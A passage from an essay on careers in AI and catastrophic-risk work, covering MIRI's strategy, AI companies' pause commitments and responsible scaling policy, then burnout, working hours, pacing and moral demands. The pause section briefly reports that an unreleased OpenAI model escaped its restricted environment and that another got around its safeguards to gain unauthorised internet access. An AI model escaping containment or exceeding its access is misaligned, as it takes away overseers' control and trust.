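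One reader objected that the failure was weak evidence. By his count, only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. He pointed out that physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to a mistaken idea of absolute rest, and then special relativity arrived suddenly. This is a good argument against concluding that the problem is beyond human ability, but a weaker one against MIRI's decision, which also depended on time. In a 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers expected AGI in under ten years, so even successful research might have come too late.

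Lisa Thiergart, then a MIRI staff member, dissented in the strategy update itself. She thought research was still MIRI's comparative advantage, and that technical work on safety standards, aimed at AI companies and government scientists, would achieve more over the next one to three years than pushing for major regulation. Nearly three years later, governments have not agreed to the halt MIRI wants. That supports her doubts about quick success, though it doesn't show that her plan would have done better.

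Another reader worried about what MIRI would do if its new strategy failed. If MIRI told everyone that alignment was extremely hard and the field then appeared to make progress, it might lose too much credibility to switch to another message. MIRI's staff replied that they also used other arguments, and that they ought to say what they believed. The worry applies to anyone whose next plan depends on the same audience's trust.

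By the end of 2025, Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list, interviews with them had drawn millions of views, and MIRI's governance team had drafted an international agreement. MIRI (2025) reported that members of Congress had credited the book with influencing their thinking, but said it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence. These remarks are closer to a change in behaviour than sales and views, which are outputs, but politicians often praise books out of politeness. MIRI planned to hire somebody to measure which of its arguments worked, which would be more useful than counting views again.

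MIRI's finances are a poor guide to whether its strategy is working. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI raised $3.4 million of the $6 million it wanted. It then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, and its reserves roughly tripled. In 2017, MIRI beat its fundraising target the same year it began the research it later gave up. Donations mostly show what donors believe, and donors may know no more than MIRI does about whether a plan will succeed.

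MIRI is now expanding its new strategy. This year it launched AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis, and in October it updated a memo on China's willingness to discuss AI governance. It has enough money in reserve to continue for years without evidence of success, so its donors would do well to ask which results would make it stop.

### Voluntary pauses by AI companies

Some people hoped that AI companies would voluntarily stop if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. The best-known promise to do so was a stopping rule in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

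On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) published a review of its original theory of change alongside the new version. Some parts had worked. The original policy had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. Within months of its introduction, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks.

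Other parts had failed. Anthropic had expected its capability thresholds to give everyone a clear signal to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such trials finish. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped, and some of the strictest protections looked impossible for one company alone.

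In the terms used above, Anthropic blamed a false assumption about measurement and a world that had changed, or at least hadn't changed as the company expected. Both explanations are plausible, but Anthropic was judging its own promise and had a commercial interest in the answer, so an outside diagnosis would also be useful.

Competition was the main argument for the new version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic now says it will delay when it has a significant lead, or when it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and regular risk reports. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause in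 other circumstances if it thinks it should.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but gave it credit for doing so openly instead of quietly breaking its word later. Anthropic said that the situation it feared, pausing while others raced ahead, had not yet happened. The episode therefore shows that a company can withdraw such a commitment before it is tested, but not what Anthropic would have done if it had clearly crossed a threshold while the commitment was still in force.

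Six months later, companies were pausing anyway. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its restricted environment. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, but noted that no formal agreement required anyone to slow down. In September, after Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that safety work needed time to catch up, the four largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). OpenAI delayed training again that month after a model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

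On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called this a precaution, not a response to any incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

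If someone planned to persuade AI companies to promise to pause, each of these events is relevant to a different assumption in that plan.

| Event in 2026 | What it suggests | What to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February: Anthropic drops its pledge | Companies may withdraw a promise that their rivals don't share | Stop relying on unconditional pledges, and work on laws or on promises that depend on what rivals do |
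| August and September: OpenAI pauses after incidents | A company may stop when it loses control of its own models | Prepare proposals for the weeks after the next incident |
| September: four companies endorse a slower pace | Their leaders will support a joint slowdown in public | Work out how each could check that the others had slowed |
| November: Anthropic delays without an incident | A company may pause briefly as a precaution | Expect more short pauses, but not necessarily long ones |

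Anthropic's November delay is the most informative about whether companies will act before something goes wrong. Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that companies pause only when an incident forces them to, or that they also pause as a precaution. OpenAI's pauses fit both views equally well. If such a delay had a 30% chance under the second view and a 10% chance under the first (a company might want the publicity, for example), the observer should now be 75% confident in the second.

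A delay of at least six weeks still isn't much to build a plan on. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he regards his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He also says that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger everybody. Since he ordered the pause himself, people should probably believe him when he says they shouldn't depend on such pauses.

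Joint pauses by competitors might also break antitrust law, according to UA.News, which reports that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. A lawyer who could settle that question might now do more good than another campaigner asking for pledges.

Another argument is that the plan had the wrong goal. Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to be responsible. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, objects that Anthropic also races to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same, and that even its best practices fall far short of what is needed. If this is right, a campaign that won every pledge it asked for could still have left most of the danger in place.

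### When a failure stops being evidence

A failure is evidence about the conditions in which it happened, and it may no longer apply when those conditions change. For this reason, the policy-careers essay advises people to retry ideas even if they failed recently. Someone who decided in February that AI companies would never pause without a binding rule would have been wrong by August. Similarly, in 2023 MIRI renewed its hopes for an international agreement, which it had long considered less promising than technical research.

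It is also a very convenient argument for anyone who doesn't want to stop. After two misses, Mara thinks there is a 32% chance that her plan is viable. Suppose a new Congress then arrives, with some chance *c* of having removed whatever made the plan unworkable. Her new estimate is

0.32 + 0.68*c*

A *c* of only about 12% is enough to get back above 40%. After almost any election, change of staff or item of news, an enthusiast could believe there was a 12% chance that things were different now, so she could go on like this for the rest of her career.

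To retry honestly, she has to say which condition caused the earlier failure and what evidence shows that it has changed. If a hostile committee chairman blocked every amendment and has since retired, she has a good case. If the staff told her they didn't want outside help and they are still there, the new Congress is irrelevant. She should also predict what will go differently and look for a much shorter test than the first one, such as two meetings with the new chairman's staff. If she has already claimed twice that conditions had changed, and failed both times, she should set *c* much lower the third time.

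## Sustaining effort over years

Mara's estimate of option A's value is based on five years of work. If she wears herself out and leaves after two, she will lose much of that value. She also can't rely on visible success to stay motivated.

### Burnout, depression and reasonable fear

The World Health Organization, in *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019), describes burnout as a syndrome resulting from chronic stress at work that has not been successfully managed. Its three dimensions are exhaustion, cynicism about the job or mental distance from it, and reduced effectiveness. They closely follow those in the work of the psychologist Christina Maslach.

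For Mara, exhaustion might mean starting every Monday already tired. Cynicism might mean deciding there is no point in checking a forecast because officials will ignore it. Inefficacy might mean feeling that she achieves nothing. According to *Leaders’ achievement goals predict employee burnout*, researchers disagree about whether inefficacy belongs in the definition of burnout. Inefficacy is an awkward measure of burnout for people who work on rare catastrophes, because even those who are well rested have little evidence that their work succeeds.

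Estimates of how common burnout is depend heavily on how it is defined. *Burnout subtypes in the German working population* puts it at 4–7% of working people. *Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria* cites an estimate of 50–60% for activists, but that estimate counts anyone who has had to cut back or stop, even temporarily, because of accumulated stress. The two figures therefore don't show that activists burn out ten times as often as other people.

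The WHO applies the term "burnout" only to work and doesn't classify it as a medical condition. Depression affects the rest of life too. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least two weeks of low mood or lost interest for most of the day, nearly every day, along with other symptoms such as disturbed sleep or thoughts of death. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Panagiota Koutsimani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between burnout and depression and concluded that the two were distinct. Renzo Bianchi and colleagues (2021) disagree, partly because they found that exhaustion was more closely related to depression than to the other two dimensions of burnout.

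This dispute matters because someone who calls their depression "burnout" may wait for a holiday to cure it. A person who stays miserable away from work, or who no longer enjoys anything, should see a doctor. Anyone thinking about suicide needs help immediately.

Fear of a real danger is different from both. Rodriguez (2026) discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast with Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking. Greenberg notes that cognitive behavioural therapists often ask anxious people to weigh the evidence for their fears. That won't help someone who has already weighed it and still thinks a catastrophe is likely. He prefers to ask, as the therapist David Burns does, where people would set their fear if they could control it with a dial. Rodriguez said she would turn hers down a long way, though not to zero. Someone can therefore decide they are more afraid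 than is useful without believing the danger is small.

### What causes burnout and what reduces it

The best evidence on what causes exhaustion comes from studies that follow workers over time. Gunnar Aronsson and colleagues (2017) reviewed such studies and found that workers with heavy workloads, little control over their work, low rewards or insecure jobs were more likely to be exhausted later. Workers who had support at work and were treated fairly were less likely to be. Other differences between the workers might explain these results.

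Burnout also seems to make work more stressful, which is a good reason to act on it early. Christina Guthier and colleagues (2020) combined 48 longitudinal studies covering about 26,000 participants and found that burnout predicted later stress at work more strongly than stress predicted later burnout. An exhausted person may, for example, fall behind and then face a larger backlog.

Maria Panagioti and colleagues (2017) combined 19 controlled studies of ways to reduce burnout among doctors. On average, the interventions lowered burnout by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a typical doctor from the 50th percentile of burnout to about the 39th. Changes to the organisation, such as lighter schedules, lowered it by 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for measures aimed at individual doctors, such as mindfulness training.

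Those effects are modest, and nobody has shown that they would be the same for researchers or campaigners. But they suggest Mara should try to change her workload before trying to get better at enduring it. If she founds the training programme in option C, she will also set other people's workloads.

Some jobs have hazards of their own. *When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that playing malicious users to test AI models can harm testers psychologically. A manager could reduce their exposure by limiting how long each tester spends on the worst material, which a general wellness course would not do.

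### Activists and people in AI safety

In *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?*, Castiglione, Waltzer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 young Californians who were active volunteers in climate groups and 17 who had dropped out. The table shows some of the obstacles the interviewees mentioned.

| Obstacle to staying | Still active | Dropped out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Burnout or overwork | 78% | 53% |
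| Competing responsibilities | 61% | 71% |
| Disagreement with the group's strategy | 17% | 53% |
| Lack of community | 17% | 47% |
| Hopelessness about the climate | 6% | 35% |
| Conflict with other members | 0% | 29% |

The people who stayed mentioned burnout more often than those who left. In groups this small, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six, so it doesn't show that burnout makes people stay. But it does suggest that many people continue despite burnout and that others leave for different reasons. Castiglione and colleagues conclude that people stay when they believe the group can succeed and feel that they belong to it. The study relies on people's own explanations, and those who left may have come to judge the group's strategy more harshly afterwards.

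Greenberg's team ran a survey this year of people working on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and similar problems. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question. Among respondents, 68% had trouble switching off from work, 59% reported some experience of burnout, 56% felt guilt and 54% felt anxiety or worry. Hopelessness or depression was less common, at 29%. About half (52%) said these challenges had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

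The sample is small and mixes several fields, so it is weak evidence about AI safety in particular. People who were struggling may have been more likely to answer, while people who had already left because of exhaustion were probably missing.

The results also don't show that the strain comes from thinking about extinction. In an international survey by *Nature*, 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Many people trying to enter AI safety face similar conditions, with short fellowships, repeated applications and few permanent jobs. If those conditions cause much of the strain, longer contracts might help more than therapy for existential dread. Some of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety fell when they began working on the problem. Among the climate activists, 57% also gave reduced anxiety as a reason for staying,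 though people whose anxiety got worse may have been less likely to join or remain.

### Hours and output

People often work longer hours when they feel that the stakes are high. In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, Pencavel (2014) reanalysed records from British munitions factories in the First World War to see how output varied with hours worked. His main data were 122 weekly averages for four groups of workers, mostly women, whose working weeks ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours.

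Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week, after which each extra hour added less than the one before. On the fitted curve, an extra hour added about 57% as much at 55 hours as it did below 49, and about 21% as much at 60. Output peaked at around 63 hours, and people who worked 70 hours produced about as much as those who worked 56.

Rest days mattered too, since for the same total hours, output was about 10% lower in weeks when people worked on Sunday. Pencavel estimates that people produced slightly more in 48 hours over six days than in 70 hours over seven.

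Pencavel calls the evidence almost anecdotal by modern standards because it has so few observations. People who fell ill from overwork were missing from the records, so he may have underestimated the damage from long hours. Wartime workers may also have pushed through tiredness that would have slowed them in peacetime. In a separate group of 43 women who did some of the heaviest work, output rose roughly in proportion to hours up to 63 hours, so the threshold isn't the same for everyone.

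It is even less clear where the threshold would be for research or policy work. A tired researcher can keep producing pages while their judgement gets worse, and may then spend days correcting mistakes. But researchers can also switch between demanding and easy tasks, and may solve a problem while out for a walk. In policy work, an hour spent answering a legislator's question the night before a vote may be worth more than a normal week's work.

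The munitions data give Mara a reason to doubt the value of a 60-hour week and to keep a day free, but they don't give her an exact limit. She could compare how many analyses she finishes, and how many errors a colleague finds in them, over several 40-hour weeks and several 50-hour weeks. She should also track both measures in the weeks after the longer ones. *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016) presents the hypothesis that a long week can leave too little time to recover and so reduce later output.

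### Choosing a pace

Suppose Mara can choose between two paces. A hard pace produces 1.2 units of work a year but carries a 25% chance each year that she will leave the field. A steady pace produces 1.0, with an 8% chance of leaving. (These figures are invented.) If she produces *a* each year and has a chance *q* of leaving at the end of it, her expected total over *n* years is

*a* × (1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>) / *q*

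| Years until the deadline | Hard pace | Steady pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.1 |

The hard pace is better if the deadline is two years away, the two paces are nearly equal at three years, and the steady pace is much better at ten. By choosing the hard pace, Mara would gain 0.18 if the deadline came at two years but lose about 2.5 if it came at ten. If she thought those two deadlines equally likely, the steady pace would therefore be better unless her work mattered about 14 times as much in the two-year case.

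If the probability of a deadline were the same every year, the hard pace would be better only if that probability were at least about 44%. Mara's 35% chance of a deadline within five years is equivalent to about 8% a year, which gives expected totals of 3.8 for the hard pace and 6.4 for the steady one.

The result depends on how much the hard pace raises her chance of leaving. If that chance rose only to 12%, the hard pace would be better even over ten years. Some people who leave come back. If 30% of those who had left returned each year, a person would eventually average 0.79 a year at the steady pace and 0.65 at the hard pace. The steady pace would still be better, but by less.

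She can also work at a steady pace and speed up when it matters. Suppose that after this year she has nine more years of steady work, with an expected total of 6.6. Working hard for all of this year would add 0.2, but the extra 17 percentage points of risk would reduce that total by 0.17 × 6.6, or about 1.1. Working hard would be worthwhile only if the extra work mattered more than five times as much as usual.

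A six-week push followed by a rest might raise her chance of leaving by only half a percentage point. She would lose 0.033 and gain 0.023, so the extra work would have to matter only about 1.4 times as much as usual to make up for the loss. Work in the last weeks before a vote on DNA screening could easily matter that much. If she learned that the deadline was a year away, she would have little future work to protect and could keep up the harder pace until then.

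Since she doesn't know the deadline, she should normally work at a pace that leaves her room for a six-week push when an opportunity appears. But eight of these pushes in a row would mean working at the hard pace for nearly a whole year, so she should also decide in advance when each one will end.

### Duty, guilt and other motives

Many people drive themselves with guilt. One respondent to Greenberg's survey wrote that, because the need was practically unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". Greenberg borrows the term "dirty fuel" from Stephen Zerfas for motivation that works by making people feel bad about themselves. It often produces results, so people are afraid to give it up. Greenberg suggests first trying other motives, such as curiosity or the company of a friend, on small, low-stakes tasks.

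Anja Van den Broeck and colleagues (2021) combined 124 samples in a meta-analysis of motivation at work. Believing that the work was valuable predicted performance better than enjoying it did. Motives such as avoiding guilt and protecting self-esteem had mixed associations with well-being. The evidence is mostly correlational, but it suggests that people can take their work seriously without punishing themselves.

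In his essay series *Replacing Guilt*, Nate Soares advises people to stop treating good works as obligations imposed from outside and to ask themselves what they care about. He also advises them not to match their mood to the state of the world, because being miserable doesn't make them more useful. For any task, he recommends deciding what standard it has to meet, then meeting it with as little effort as possible. A forecaster might spend a week checking the numbers in a forecast but only an hour on the slides.

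Soares's approach gives people little reason to help strangers if they find they don't care much about them, whereas a duty would still apply. Guilt can also be warranted. If Mara carelessly published a way around DNA screening, she ought to feel bad about it, and the feeling might make her more careful. Soares's advice suits people who feel guilty for resting much better than people who have done something wrong.

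Yudkowsky's 2022 post *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* offers a motive for people who expect to fail. He proposes that they take satisfaction in raising humanity's odds of survival, measured on a logarithmic scale where each doubling of the odds counts as one point. Raising the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million earns a point, and so does raising it from a third to a half.

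This gives pessimists something to achieve, but the scale is a bad guide to choosing between projects. The first improvement is 1 ppm and the second is about 167,000 ppm, so anyone able to choose between them would be making a serious mistake by treating them as equal. The gloomy framing may also discourage people who were more hopeful. The climate activists who dropped out mentioned hopelessness far more often than those who stayed. Ladish's advice to play to one's outs may suit hopeful people better.

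Todd describes a calmer motive in his interview with Qureshi. He feels less stressed when he has worked out what he can do and is doing his best, even though nobody can guarantee that AI will go well. He is also somewhat grateful to play any part in such an important event. This motive doesn't depend on success or on believing that one person will save the world. Rodriguez, by contrast, found that much of her guilt came from thinking she might be one of the few people who could make a difference.

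But wanting to do one's part may not be enough to keep someone involved. Among the climate activists, similar shares of those who stayed (50%) and those who left (53%) said they acted because it was right, whether or not it would succeed. People also have to decide for themselves how large their part is. Someone could justify signing only one petition this way, while someone else could take on as much as they can physically bear.

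### How much morality can demand

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the classic argument that morality demands a lot of people. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), he wrote that people ought to prevent something very bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. An evening of board games seems trivial compared with a pandemic, so if Mara applied the principle to each evening separately, she would have to work every evening.

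Some philosophers reject a principle that demands so much. Susan Wolf argued in *Moral Saints* (1982) that someone wholly devoted to doing good would have no room for many things that make a life worth living, such as music, sport or cooking. Samuel Scheffler argued the same year that morality allows people to give their own projects more weight than an impartial view would give them. Singer's defenders can reply that these conclusions are easy to accept for people who aren't in danger.

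Liam Murphy's theory comes closer to Todd's motive. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Murphy argues that people don't have to do more than they would have to if everyone did their fair share. But suppose two adults see two children drowning, and one adult walks away. Under this theory, the other has done their fair share after saving one child, but most people would say they should save the second as well. Few people work on catastrophic risks, so those who do are often in the position of the adult who stayed.

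There is also a good reply for someone who accepts Singer's principle. People are only obliged to do what they can, and although any one extra evening seems manageable, nobody can work every evening for ten years. Mara should therefore judge a whole pattern of work by what it would achieve over the years. On the figures above, the steady pace does more good over ten years than the hard one, so choosing it isn't selfish even by Singer's standard.

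Critics say that this lets people use self-care as an excuse, since anyone can claim to need more rest and nobody else can easily check. Some people do this, and the pace calculation supports only as much rest as helps a person keep working. But people can also easily make the opposite mistake, demanding too much of themselves and calling it dedication until they have to stop. Mara can guard against both mistakes by setting her hours when she is neither exhausted nor panicked, and asking whether she would think them reasonable for a colleague with the same job and health.

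She shouldn't have to justify all her rest by its effect on her work, though. If every walk has to make her more productive, she will start judging her walks, and they will stop being restful. Her life also matters apart from her work, and she can reasonably spend part of it on things that do nothing to prevent a pandemic.

### Practical supports

Savings let a person leave a bad job before it exhausts them, then wait for a suitable one. Mara's savings will last one year. If she found part-time paid work that covered half her living costs, they would last two, though she would have less time for her plan. She could also ask for a longer grant instead of applying again every few months. The budget should include holidays and sick leave for her and anyone she hires.

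Colleagues may matter more than any private habit. The climate activists mentioned community more often than any other reason for staying, and 94% of both groups named it. Of those still active, 56% mentioned being trained or mentored by other members, compared with 12% of those who had left. Some activists also described a vicious circle in which volunteers became unreliable and the most committed members took over their work, then burned out. Mara could reduce that danger by sharing each important task with someone who can take it over, and by dropping some tasks when people leave instead of passing them all to those who remain.

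Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one general news story a day. News is harder to limit when it is part of the job. For a fast-moving field such as AI, he suggests choosing a few trusted sources and ignoring the rest. Most alarming articles remind readers of a danger they already knew about. He compares constantly checking the news to the habit of a friend who is afraid of flying and studies the weather before every trip. The friend flies regularly but never becomes less afraid, because he learns only that flying is safe if he checks the weather.

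The evidence that limiting news helps is modest. In a randomised trial, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid American Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. The users' well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, and they knew less about the news. Mara mustn't miss a vote on her bill, so she could read about biosecurity for half an hour on set days and ask a colleague to phone her about anything urgent.

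Planned breaks are better than breaks forced by a collapse, because a person can arrange cover and won't need as long to recover. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Jessica de Bloom and colleagues found that holidays improved well-being by about 0.43 standard deviations, but that most of the gain disappeared within a few weeks of returning to work, so a holiday won't make up for a workload that is too heavy for the rest of the year. Among the climate activists, 35% of those who had left said that breaks had helped them stay involved, compared with 11% of those still active. This may be because people who are already close to leaving take more breaks. Mara should schedule hers before she feels she needs them.

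Breaks also need to leave people rested. Greenberg recommends replacing an activity that leaves a person tense, such as scrolling through social media, with one that meets the same need and that they will be glad to have done. A walk or a call with a friend could replace scrolling, but an evening statistics course would not, because it meets a different need.

Finally, people should be able to leave without shame. One of the climate activists quit because their father had cancer. Others leave because the work doesn't suit them or they have given what they can. If a group treats every departure as a betrayal, its members will hide their exhaustion until they can't work at all, and will be less likely to return. Mara could agree with her colleagues at the start that anyone may leave after a month's notice and a proper handover. If she leaves, she can introduce her replacement to the officials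 who trust her, pass on her models and forecast records, and stay available for occasional questions.
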